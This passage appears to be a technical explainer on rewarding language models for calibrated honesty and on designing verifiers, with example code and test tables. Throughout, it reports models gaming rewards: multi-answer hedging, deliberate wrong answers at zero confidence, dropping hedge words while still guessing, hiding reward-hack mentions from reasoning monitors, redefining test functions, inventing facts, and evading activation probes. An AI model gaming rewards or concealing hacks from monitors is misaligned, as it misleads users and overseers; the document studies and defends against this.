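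The skill only partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training a version with the same reward cut its calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459, close to the 0.451 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the trained version answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it must still have been badly overconfident.

### Flagging a single claim

A long answer may be sound except for one step. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the doubtful step with "I don't know" often left an incoherent solution, because later steps depend on earlier ones. They therefore kept the step and had the model attach a confidence and a short explanation to each claim. The interface highlights any claim whose confidence falls below the reader's threshold. Such an answer is deliberately hedged, since it both states a claim and warns against relying on it.

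The training data had labels only for final answers, so the researchers had to combine the claim confidences into one number before applying the Brier penalty. They tried two ways:

- **Multiplying them.** Ten steps at 80% give about 11% overall. That could be a fair figure for a wrong solution, but it lets the model overstate its confidence in every step.
- **Taking the lowest.** To reach 11% overall, the model has to give some step a confidence of 11%, which encourages it to find the weakest one.

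Taking the lowest worked better than multiplying for single claims. With GPT-5 judging which claims were correct, it gained 0.301 on the same logarithmic scale, compared with 0.183 for multiplying and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had a lower calibration error (0.130 against 0.258), but its confidence hardly varied with whether a claim was true. Its error was low because 89% of its claims were correct, so high confidence in everything was close to its actual accuracy.

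### Putting the threshold in the question

A user could also state the threshold t in the prompt and get either an answer or an abstention, with no hedge. Wu and colleagues tried this first, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, but the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes a penalty of 9 count no more than a penalty of 1 in a group with only two different rewards. The researchers removed the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. As the requested confidence rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about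 68% to 81%.

This gives the user real control, although 81% falls short of the 90% they asked for. He and colleagues also found that an RLCR model they trained for comparison stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a reader couldn't tell 82% from 88%. Their own model responded to differences of 0.01 in the prompt. But each response still has to count as either an answer or an abstention, so the verifier would need a rule for responses that contain both.

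### When several answers are the task

The medical model that put several diagnoses in one box was hacking its reward, but Puri and colleagues deliberately reward nearly the same output. In their multi-answer RLVR, they prompt a model for K different candidates, each in its own numbered slot, and the reward is the number of correct candidates. If a question has only one right answer, the reward is 1 when any candidate matches it and 0 otherwise. The average of this reward over questions is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds.

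In one of their examples, a model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. Suppose those figures are accurate and exactly one diagnosis is right. If the task is to name one diagnosis and the grader uses substring matching, "tuberculosis" scores 0.4 on average and a list of all three scores 1. The list beats an honest single answer without better medical judgement, so the score no longer measures what its designer intended. If the task is to name three, every response has three chances, so a model can score higher only by choosing better candidates. A reader who asked for three possibilities also knows that most of them will be wrong.

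The list is therefore a correct response if the number of guesses is fixed in advance and known to the reader, and a hack otherwise. Even with a fixed number, three copies of the right answer would earn 3 without a rule against duplicates, because the reward counts correct candidates. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Vector Policy Optimization* that the original method gives a set with duplicates a reward of zero. A model could also try to fit two diagnoses into one slot, but the medical runs required each candidate to match a reference answer exactly.

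On medical questions with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained to give multiple answers averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.67 for a model trained to give one answer and then prompted for three. Both models' first diagnosis was right 42% of the time. When the single-answer model was asked for only one diagnosis, it was right 50% of the time. Readers who want only the best guess therefore seem worse off with a list, which is another reason to decide before training whether the model should give one answer or several.

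Puri and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a confidence for each candidate, with a Brier penalty averaged over the set. When only one answer can be right, the format rules require the confidences to add up to no more than 1, so the model can't assign 90% confidence to each of three rival answers.

### Wrong answers with zero confidence

Models can also exploit a reward based on confidence scores. If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score of 0, while an attempt with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average, even when the model reports its confidence accurately. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0.

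Adding the correctness reward removes the incentive to make deliberate errors. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, its chance of being right, and is never below the 0 that a deliberate error earns. This depends on the size of the correctness reward. Halving it to 0.5 would make the average p(p − 0.5), so any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success would earn less on average than a wrong answer with zero confidence.

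The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. When it is combined with a correctness reward of 1, a model whose chance of being right is below about 65% (using natural logarithms) gets a higher reward on average by answering wrongly on purpose than by making an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The prompt allowed it to reply −1 with zero confidence if it was really unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score replied −1 nearly every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below the Brier version. The loophole may have been easy to find in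 the game because many of the questions were close to guesswork and the prompt described the response that exploited it.

A wrong answer in the answer tags isn't always a sign of this hack. One of the mathematics models, which had some supervised training before RLCR, often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then put a seemingly random number in the tags. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy on unfamiliar tests from 43.8% to 49.8%. Damani and colleagues attribute the problem to formatting habits learned from mathematics, which is plausible because their reward gave the model no incentive to withhold a right answer.

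The Brier reward still gives a model little incentive to try hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward alone. The Brier reward also can't fix a faulty correctness check. A vague answer that the grader always accepts, such as "a number between 0 and 10", earns the full reward if the model states a confidence of 1.

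### Penalising the words and keeping the guess

A designer who doesn't want to redesign the output might simply deduct points for hedging words. Suppose the deduction is 0.3, with a = 0.2 and λ = 1 as before, and the model has a 70% chance of being right:

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "Probably 42" | 0.10 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 |
| "42" | 0.40 |

The model does best by deleting "probably" and keeping the guess, because deleting the word gains 0.3 at any level of confidence. The deduction doesn't affect whether a plain answer earns more than an abstention, since neither contains the word. It therefore discourages the model from warning the reader without discouraging it from guessing.

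Google has seen a similar effect with a different kind of admission, a model's mentions of its own reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less.

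The analogy is limited because this was one small run, not part of any production model, and it concerned private reasoning about reward hacks, whereas a hedge is part of the answer that a user reads. A guess can also be acceptable if the reader knows it is one, whereas a hack is a fault even when it is disclosed. A penalty on hedging words might help if it removed phrases that a model had been adding to every answer. To tell whether the penalty helped, a designer would have to track the rate of wrong answers as well as the rate of hedging, because a fall in hedging alone could mean either that the model guesses less or that it no longer labels its guesses.

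## How should a verifier for honesty rewards be built and tested?

A verifier for honesty rewards should work out what a response commits to before it looks at the reference answer. Right and wrong guesses then go through the same steps until the final comparison, which removes the advantage hedging has under a verifier that checks the reference answer first.

The design below sorts every response into one of five classes. A response with one clear commitment is correct, wrong or abstained. A response is contradictory if its commitments conflict, such as when it gives both an answer and an abstention, or two different answers. It is malformed if the parser can't read any commitment in it. Some of these rules come from published honesty runs, but nobody appears to have trained a model with the whole design.

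### A verifier with five classes

```python
def grade(response, reference, a, lam):
    text = final_text(response)          # the response without its reasoning
    slots = find_slots(text)

    if len(slots) == 0:
        return "malformed", -lam
    if len(slots) > 1:
        label = "contradictory" if contents_differ(slots) else "malformed"
        return label, -lam

    kind, value = read_slot(slots[0])
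    if kind == "mixed":                  # the abstention phrase plus other text
        return "contradictory", -lam
    if kind == "unreadable":
        return "malformed", -lam

    if kind == "abstention":
        label, reward = "abstained", a
    elif equivalent(value, reference):   # first use of the reference answer
        label, reward = "correct", 1
    else:
        label, reward = "wrong", -lam

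    if conflicts(text, kind):            # looks only outside the slot
        label = "contradictory"          # the reward stays the same
    return label, reward
```

The first line removes the model's reasoning, so that "I don't know yet whether n is even" doesn't count as an abstention when it appears there. If the reasoning hits the length limit, there is no final text and the verifier treats the response as malformed, which is a false alarm if the model was making progress on a long problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that leaving cut-off responses out of the training update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

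Counting cut-off responses as abstentions in a training reward would be a mistake, because a model would get the abstention reward *a* for rambling until it ran out of space. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) counts them this way when it tests how models respond to stated scoring rules.

**Allowing exactly one slot** blocks a response that puts 42 in one box and "I don't know" in another. *Logic-RL* similarly requires each tag to appear only once. NVIDIA's last-marker rule keeps intermediate results from being taken as the final answer, but removing the reasoning first already eliminates most of them. The one-slot rule still wrongly flags responses that box each step of the final explanation or split one correct answer between two boxes, so the prompt should specify that only one box is allowed.

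**Allowing one answer or one fixed phrase.** *Honesty Is a Race* and *Abstain-R1* already ask for a fixed "I don't know" in the answer slot. A verifier that accepts only that phrase or a single value in the slot rejects "42, or I don't know", "42 or 43" and "a number between 0 and 10". Its false alarms are mostly honest responses with the wrong wording, such as "I do not know" or "42 km". The parser should ignore differences in capitals, apostrophes and full stops, and the designer should read a sample of the malformed responses to find others that the parser should accept.

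The abstention phrase must also never be a possible correct answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems where "Unknown" is sometimes the correct verdict, and its reward checks that verdict against the reference label like any other. A designer who used "unknown" as the abstention phrase on such problems would give some correct answers less than full reward.

*VeriLogic* scores an unreadable final answer as zero, the same as a wrong one. In a ternary reward with a = 0, abstaining earns zero, so the code above gives malformed responses −λ.

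The grader should decide whether a response abstains before it sees the reference answer. The grading prompt in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* includes the reference to give the judge context. That may be fine in a benchmark, but in training it would let the correctness of a guess influence whether the response counts as an abstention.

The verifier should check the text outside the answer slot for "I don't know" beside a boxed answer, or for a phrase such as "the answer is 42" beside a boxed abstention. Such text can't raise the reward, because the reward depends only on the slot. The check is still useful because a response that states 42 and then boxes "I don't know" gives the reader a guess while earning the reward for abstaining.

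It is also the step most prone to false alarms. Some logic puzzles have characters who say "I don't know", and a good solution may quote them. A model might also write "I don't know why the question mentions the colour of the train" and then solve the problem correctly.

### What a contradiction should cost

The code penalises a contradiction between or within slots but only relabels one that involves the surrounding text, because the two checks differ in reliability. The table compares three ways of scoring a contradictory response with one answer, using the running example (p = 0.6, a = 0.2 and λ = 1). The last column shows how much a plain answer loses on average if the verifier flags it by mistake.

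| Reward for a contradictory response | Average for a hedge | Average loss from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| −λ | −1.00 | 1.20 |
| The lower of a and what the answer would earn | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Whatever the slot earns, if it holds the answer | 0.20 | 0 |

Suppose the check on surrounding text flagged 13.1% of plain answers, the rate at which phrase matching mistook answers for abstentions in the study by Vasisht and colleagues. If each flagged answer received −λ, the model would need a 69% chance of being right, rather than 60%, before answering scored better than abstaining. This would train the model to abstain on questions that the designer wanted it to answer. Leaving the reward unchanged when an answer is flagged avoids this, and also avoids training the model to delete honest expressions of doubt.

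When the prompt asks for one choice and the response makes two contradictory ones in different slots, the full penalty is reasonable because the contradiction is much harder to misidentify.

Under these rules, a response earns what a plain answer would, what a plain abstention would, or −λ. The choice among the three doesn't depend on whether the guess is right, so no hedge can earn more on average than the better of answering and abstaining. This guarantee covers only this function, and if the designer adds a second reward that searches the text for "I don't know", a hedge can again earn more than either.

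For tasks that don't suit a fixed slot, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses a simple rule to classify free-text responses, as a check on a language-model grader. A response is an abstention if its first sentence contains one of ten phrases, such as "I don't know" or "not sure". Otherwise, it is correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it as a whole phrase, and wrong if not.

This rule treats "The answer is 42. I don't know." as an ordinary answer and "I don't know. The answer is 42." as an abstention, whether or not 42 is right, so neither form earns extra reward. But it accepts "42 or 43" as correct, because it looks for the reference answer anywhere in the text. Its list of abstention phrases also includes "unknown", so a response that named the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier would count as an abstention.

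### A test set

NVIDIA advises developers to test each verifier at its decision boundary, where acceptable variation ends and false positives begin. Its suggested test cases include a standard correct answer, a valid alternative form, a near miss, empty output, several final-answer markers, and missing, malformed or ambiguous answers. They don't include an abstention, so a designer has to add one.

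Each test response should go through the verifier twice, once with 42 as the reference answer and once with a number that the response doesn't contain. The table gives the expected results for both runs, again with a = 0.2 and λ = 1.

| Response | Expected class (42 right / 42 wrong) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{42}` | correct / wrong | 1 / −1 |
| `\boxed{142}` | wrong / wrong | −1 / −1 |
| `\boxed{I don't know}` | abstained / abstained | 0.2 / 0.2 |
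| `\boxed{42}` On reflection, `\boxed{I don't know}` | contradictory / contradictory | −1 / −1 |
| `\boxed{I don't know}` My guess is `\boxed{42}` | contradictory / contradictory | −1 / −1 |
| `\boxed{42}` or `\boxed{43}` | contradictory / contradictory | −1 / −1 |
| `\boxed{42, or I don't know}` | contradictory / contradictory | −1 / −1 |
| I don't know how to solve this. `\boxed{42}` | contradictory / contradictory | 1 / −1 |
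| The answer is 42. `\boxed{I don't know}` | contradictory / contradictory | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Probably 42, but I am unsure. `\boxed{42}` | correct / wrong | 1 / −1 |
| "I don't know yet" in the reasoning, then `\boxed{42}` | correct / wrong | 1 / −1 |
| The answer is 42. | malformed / malformed | −1 / −1 |

The second run is essential. Suppose a verifier checks the last box and then searches the whole response for "I don't know". When 42 is right, it gives the fifth and eighth responses 1, so a test with only the matching reference would reveal at most a generous grade. The fault appears when 42 is wrong and the same responses earn 0.2.

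The two results are enough to tell whether a form of hedging can pay. Let u be the reward when the guess is right, v the reward when it is wrong, and p\* = (a + λ)/(1 + λ) the threshold at which answering and abstaining are worth the same. The form never beats both alternatives if

- u ≤ 1,
- v ≤ a, and
- p\*u + (1 − p\*)v ≤ a.

The average reward for the better of answering and abstaining is a at every p up to the threshold, then rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1. The average reward for a hedge is a straight line from v at p = 0 to u at p = 1. So if a hedge beats both answering and abstaining at any p, it also beats them at p = 0, at p = 1 or at the threshold.

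In the running example, the third condition is 0.6u + 0.4v ≤ 0.2. The answer-first hedge scores 0.68 and fails. A verifier that gives full reward for a right hedge but half the penalty for a wrong one also fails, with a score of 0.40, even though it punishes wrong hedges. A program can check these conditions on thousands of generated responses.

### Testing beyond a fixed list

Twelve responses can't cover every way of writing an answer. Xin's rewrites of reference answers were certain to keep the meaning, so every rejection was an error, and the audit could collect 307,420 verdicts without a human judge. Abstention tests can use the same method by adding spaces, changing apostrophes or moving a full stop in each test response and checking that its class stays the same.

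In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) searches for faults in verifiers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty and strict verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and code, ran both on the same generated responses, and looked for responses that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected. One fault was "contradiction blindness", where a verifier ignores inconsistent final answers.

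In Ray's arithmetic tests, a verifier that took the first number in the response as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, adding a check for contradictions removed none of those, and stricter number matching then cut it to zero. Most of the improvement on these cases therefore came from requiring a marked answer, but none of Ray's test categories combined an answer with an abstention.

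A strict checker can also reject good responses. When Ray ran 100 of the arithmetic cases through existing software, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as final. A stricter checker accepted none of them. It could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify, but both accepted all 40 correct ones. The stricter checker might have rejected some correct responses if the test had included a wider range of them.

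Ray also let two simple search programs choose among fixed response templates to maximise the reward. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, one reached an average reward of 0.967 while only 15.4% of its responses were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and correctness were both about 0.76. This shows that the faults are easy to find by trial and error, but it doesn't show how fast a language model would find them, because none was involved.

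After running generated tests, a person should audit real responses. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to disprove false theorems, using a small program to check each proposed counterexample. They audited the programs' decisions instead of the code because the decisions determine the reward. One of the researchers judged 177 proposals from trained models and agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

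An audit of a verifier for honesty rewards should draw a fixed number of responses from each class, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses would appear about twice in a purely random sample of 177.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested in training

Training runs with honesty rewards have used the fixed slot and the fixed abstention phrase, but had no comparison run without them. Researchers have tested several broader safeguards against reward hacking in training, but none of these tests included a reward for abstaining.

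*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison of verifiers. Its puzzles describe trains, some going east and some west, and ask for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A verifier that checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list of answers, such as "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west". The paper's isomorphic verification renames every train and car, then tests the same rule again. A real rule still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

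Two training runs of Olmo-3-7B differed only in the verifier. With the simple verifier, the training reward and the reward under renaming began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With isomorphic verification, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run per verifier on one type of puzzle, but the difference is large.

The renaming itself would do nothing about hedges. The paired test above uses a similar idea, since it keeps the response fixed and changes something that should not affect whether the response counts as an abstention.

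A designer may not know which responses a verifier is wrongly accepting. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the designer can't find out from the training record alone. The same responses, rewards and gradients would appear whether all the accepted responses were right or some were wrong, so someone has to supply outside information. That information is easier to supply for hedges than for most errors, because anyone who reads the response can see the "I don't know".

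The paper's remedy, projected audit correction, audits some of the accepted responses to check whether they are truly correct. It computes the change to the model that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would alter how fast overall acceptance grows. The probability taken from the errors therefore goes to correct responses.

To test this, the researchers had a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, replace strings of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct with audits of every accepted response, and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them. These are averages over five seeds. However, the audits were always accurate,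 and the researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce the errors beforehand.

Adding penalties for particular tricks is simpler, and the evidence for it is weaker. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on medical multiple-choice questions with the reward

R = R_correct − 0.5 P_answer − 0.3 P_structure.

The first penalty applies when the text in the reasoning tags resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", which suggests the model skipped the reasoning. The second applies when the model writes too much before the reasoning tag. The table shows the percentage of responses that broke these rules for models trained without and with the composite reward.

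| Model | Familiar test, without | Familiar test, with | New test, without | New test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23 | 5 | 45 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 11 | 6 | 32 | 36 |

The penalties helped Qwen on both tests but Llama only on the familiar one. Training used 1,000 questions and each test had 200, so the small differences may be noise. Tarek and Beheshti also measured violations with the same kind of rules that set the penalties, so a model that had only learned to avoid the stock phrases would look as good as one that had started to reason properly.

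Their definition of R_correct also leaves out a case, as some honesty rewards do. It gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, although it covers right answers in the right format and wrong answers in either format.

### Penalising flagged responses or screening them out

When a detector flags a response, the designer can lower its reward or drop it from the update. *Steering RL Training* compared the two options with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, using three runs per setting. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests, and without any safeguard it ended up doing so 79% of the time.

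With a perfect detector, cheating was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Across all runs, including those with imperfect detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Penalties did more harm when the detector was inaccurate, because they also punished honest solutions. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening scored about 2.3 points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

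Screening failed because dropping many responses left few in each update, which gave the cheating responses that the detector missed more influence. In one of the failed penalty runs, the penalty was so small that the average cheating response still scored above the overall average, so training kept reinforcing cheating.

The arithmetic for hedges supports the same conclusion. If an answer-first verifier is already in use and a detector catches 90% of hedges, screening would reduce a hedge's expected advantage in the earlier group of eight responses from +0.42 to +0.04. Screening with an imperfect detector could never make the advantage negative, but giving caught hedges a reward of −1 would change it to about −0.90. The five-class verifier depends less on detection, because if the check outside the slot misses a conflict, the response receives only the slot's reward.

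A larger follow-up with ten runs per setting, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), complicates the case for penalties. Some of its detectors were probes, which read the model's internal activations. When training penalized outputs that a probe flagged, the model learned to change its activations so that the probe missed the cheating. Screening prevented this, though the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening had no such benefit when the detector was a language model.

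One of their tasks resembles honesty training. The model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to invent facts because the added detail raised its reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A basic language-model detector didn't help. A stronger one, set to flag more responses and combined with easier training examples, reduced the rate of this hack by 86 percentage points, while an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The model wasn't rewarded for saying that it didn't know a fact, so the experiment doesn't show how such a reward would interact with the detector.

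Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that this patchy evidence is typical. Only seven of its 58 studies tested a defence during reinforcement learning against wrong responses that a model can learn to get accepted, and each of the seven covered one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The survey also describes rewards as either 0 or 1, so its account of verifier errors does not cover abstentions.

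Its main conclusion still applies to hedging. Random grading errors mostly slow training, whereas errors a model can trigger at will may ruin it. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. An answer-first verifier that always accepts "I don't know" gives the model a reliable trigger, although the reward is smaller because a wrong hedge earns only a.

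### What to log during training

The verifier should record the rate of each class at every step, because a single success rate can hide large differences. Zouak and colleagues sorted each response into one of seven outcomes and compared two rewards. The resulting models succeeded on 50.2% and 49.7% of false theorems, but the first gave up on 2% of them and the second on 10%. The second also recognised 65% of true theorems, none of which had appeared in training, while the first recognised 34%.

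Class rates are more informative when split by how often the model solved each question before training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a penalty slightly above the break-even point led the model to abstain on 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. An overall abstention rate would hide that difference. Accuracy on answered questions can rise simply because the model skips hard ones, so it means little without the abstention rate.

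NVIDIA recommends keeping the extracted answer and a note of whether extraction succeeded. A verifier for honesty rewards should also keep the grade for the answer in the slot when the surrounding text changes the label to contradictory. Without that grade, researchers can't tell from the log whether "I don't know" appears mostly with wrong guesses, as it would if the doubt were honest, or with nearly every answer.

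The second thing to track is the gap between the training reward and an independent check of the same responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, and the verifier's error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. Measuring a grader once before training is not enough. In *Steering RL Training*, a language-model detector's accuracy at identifying cheating fell from 67% before training to about 50% during it.

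For hedging, the independent check could be a person or a different kind of grader that counts every hedge as an ordinary answer. If a model hedged on everything in the running example, its average reward would be 0.68 under an answer-first verifier and 0.20 under the independent check. But if only one response in twenty were a hedge, the gap would be 0.024, which could easily be lost in noise. Contradictory responses would already make up 5% of the total, so counting them should reveal the problem earlier.

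The independent check also has to cover responses that the verifier labeled correct or abstained, because new forms of hedging would be among them. A random audit of 200 responses has an 87% chance of including at least one hedge if 1% of responses are hedges, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% are.
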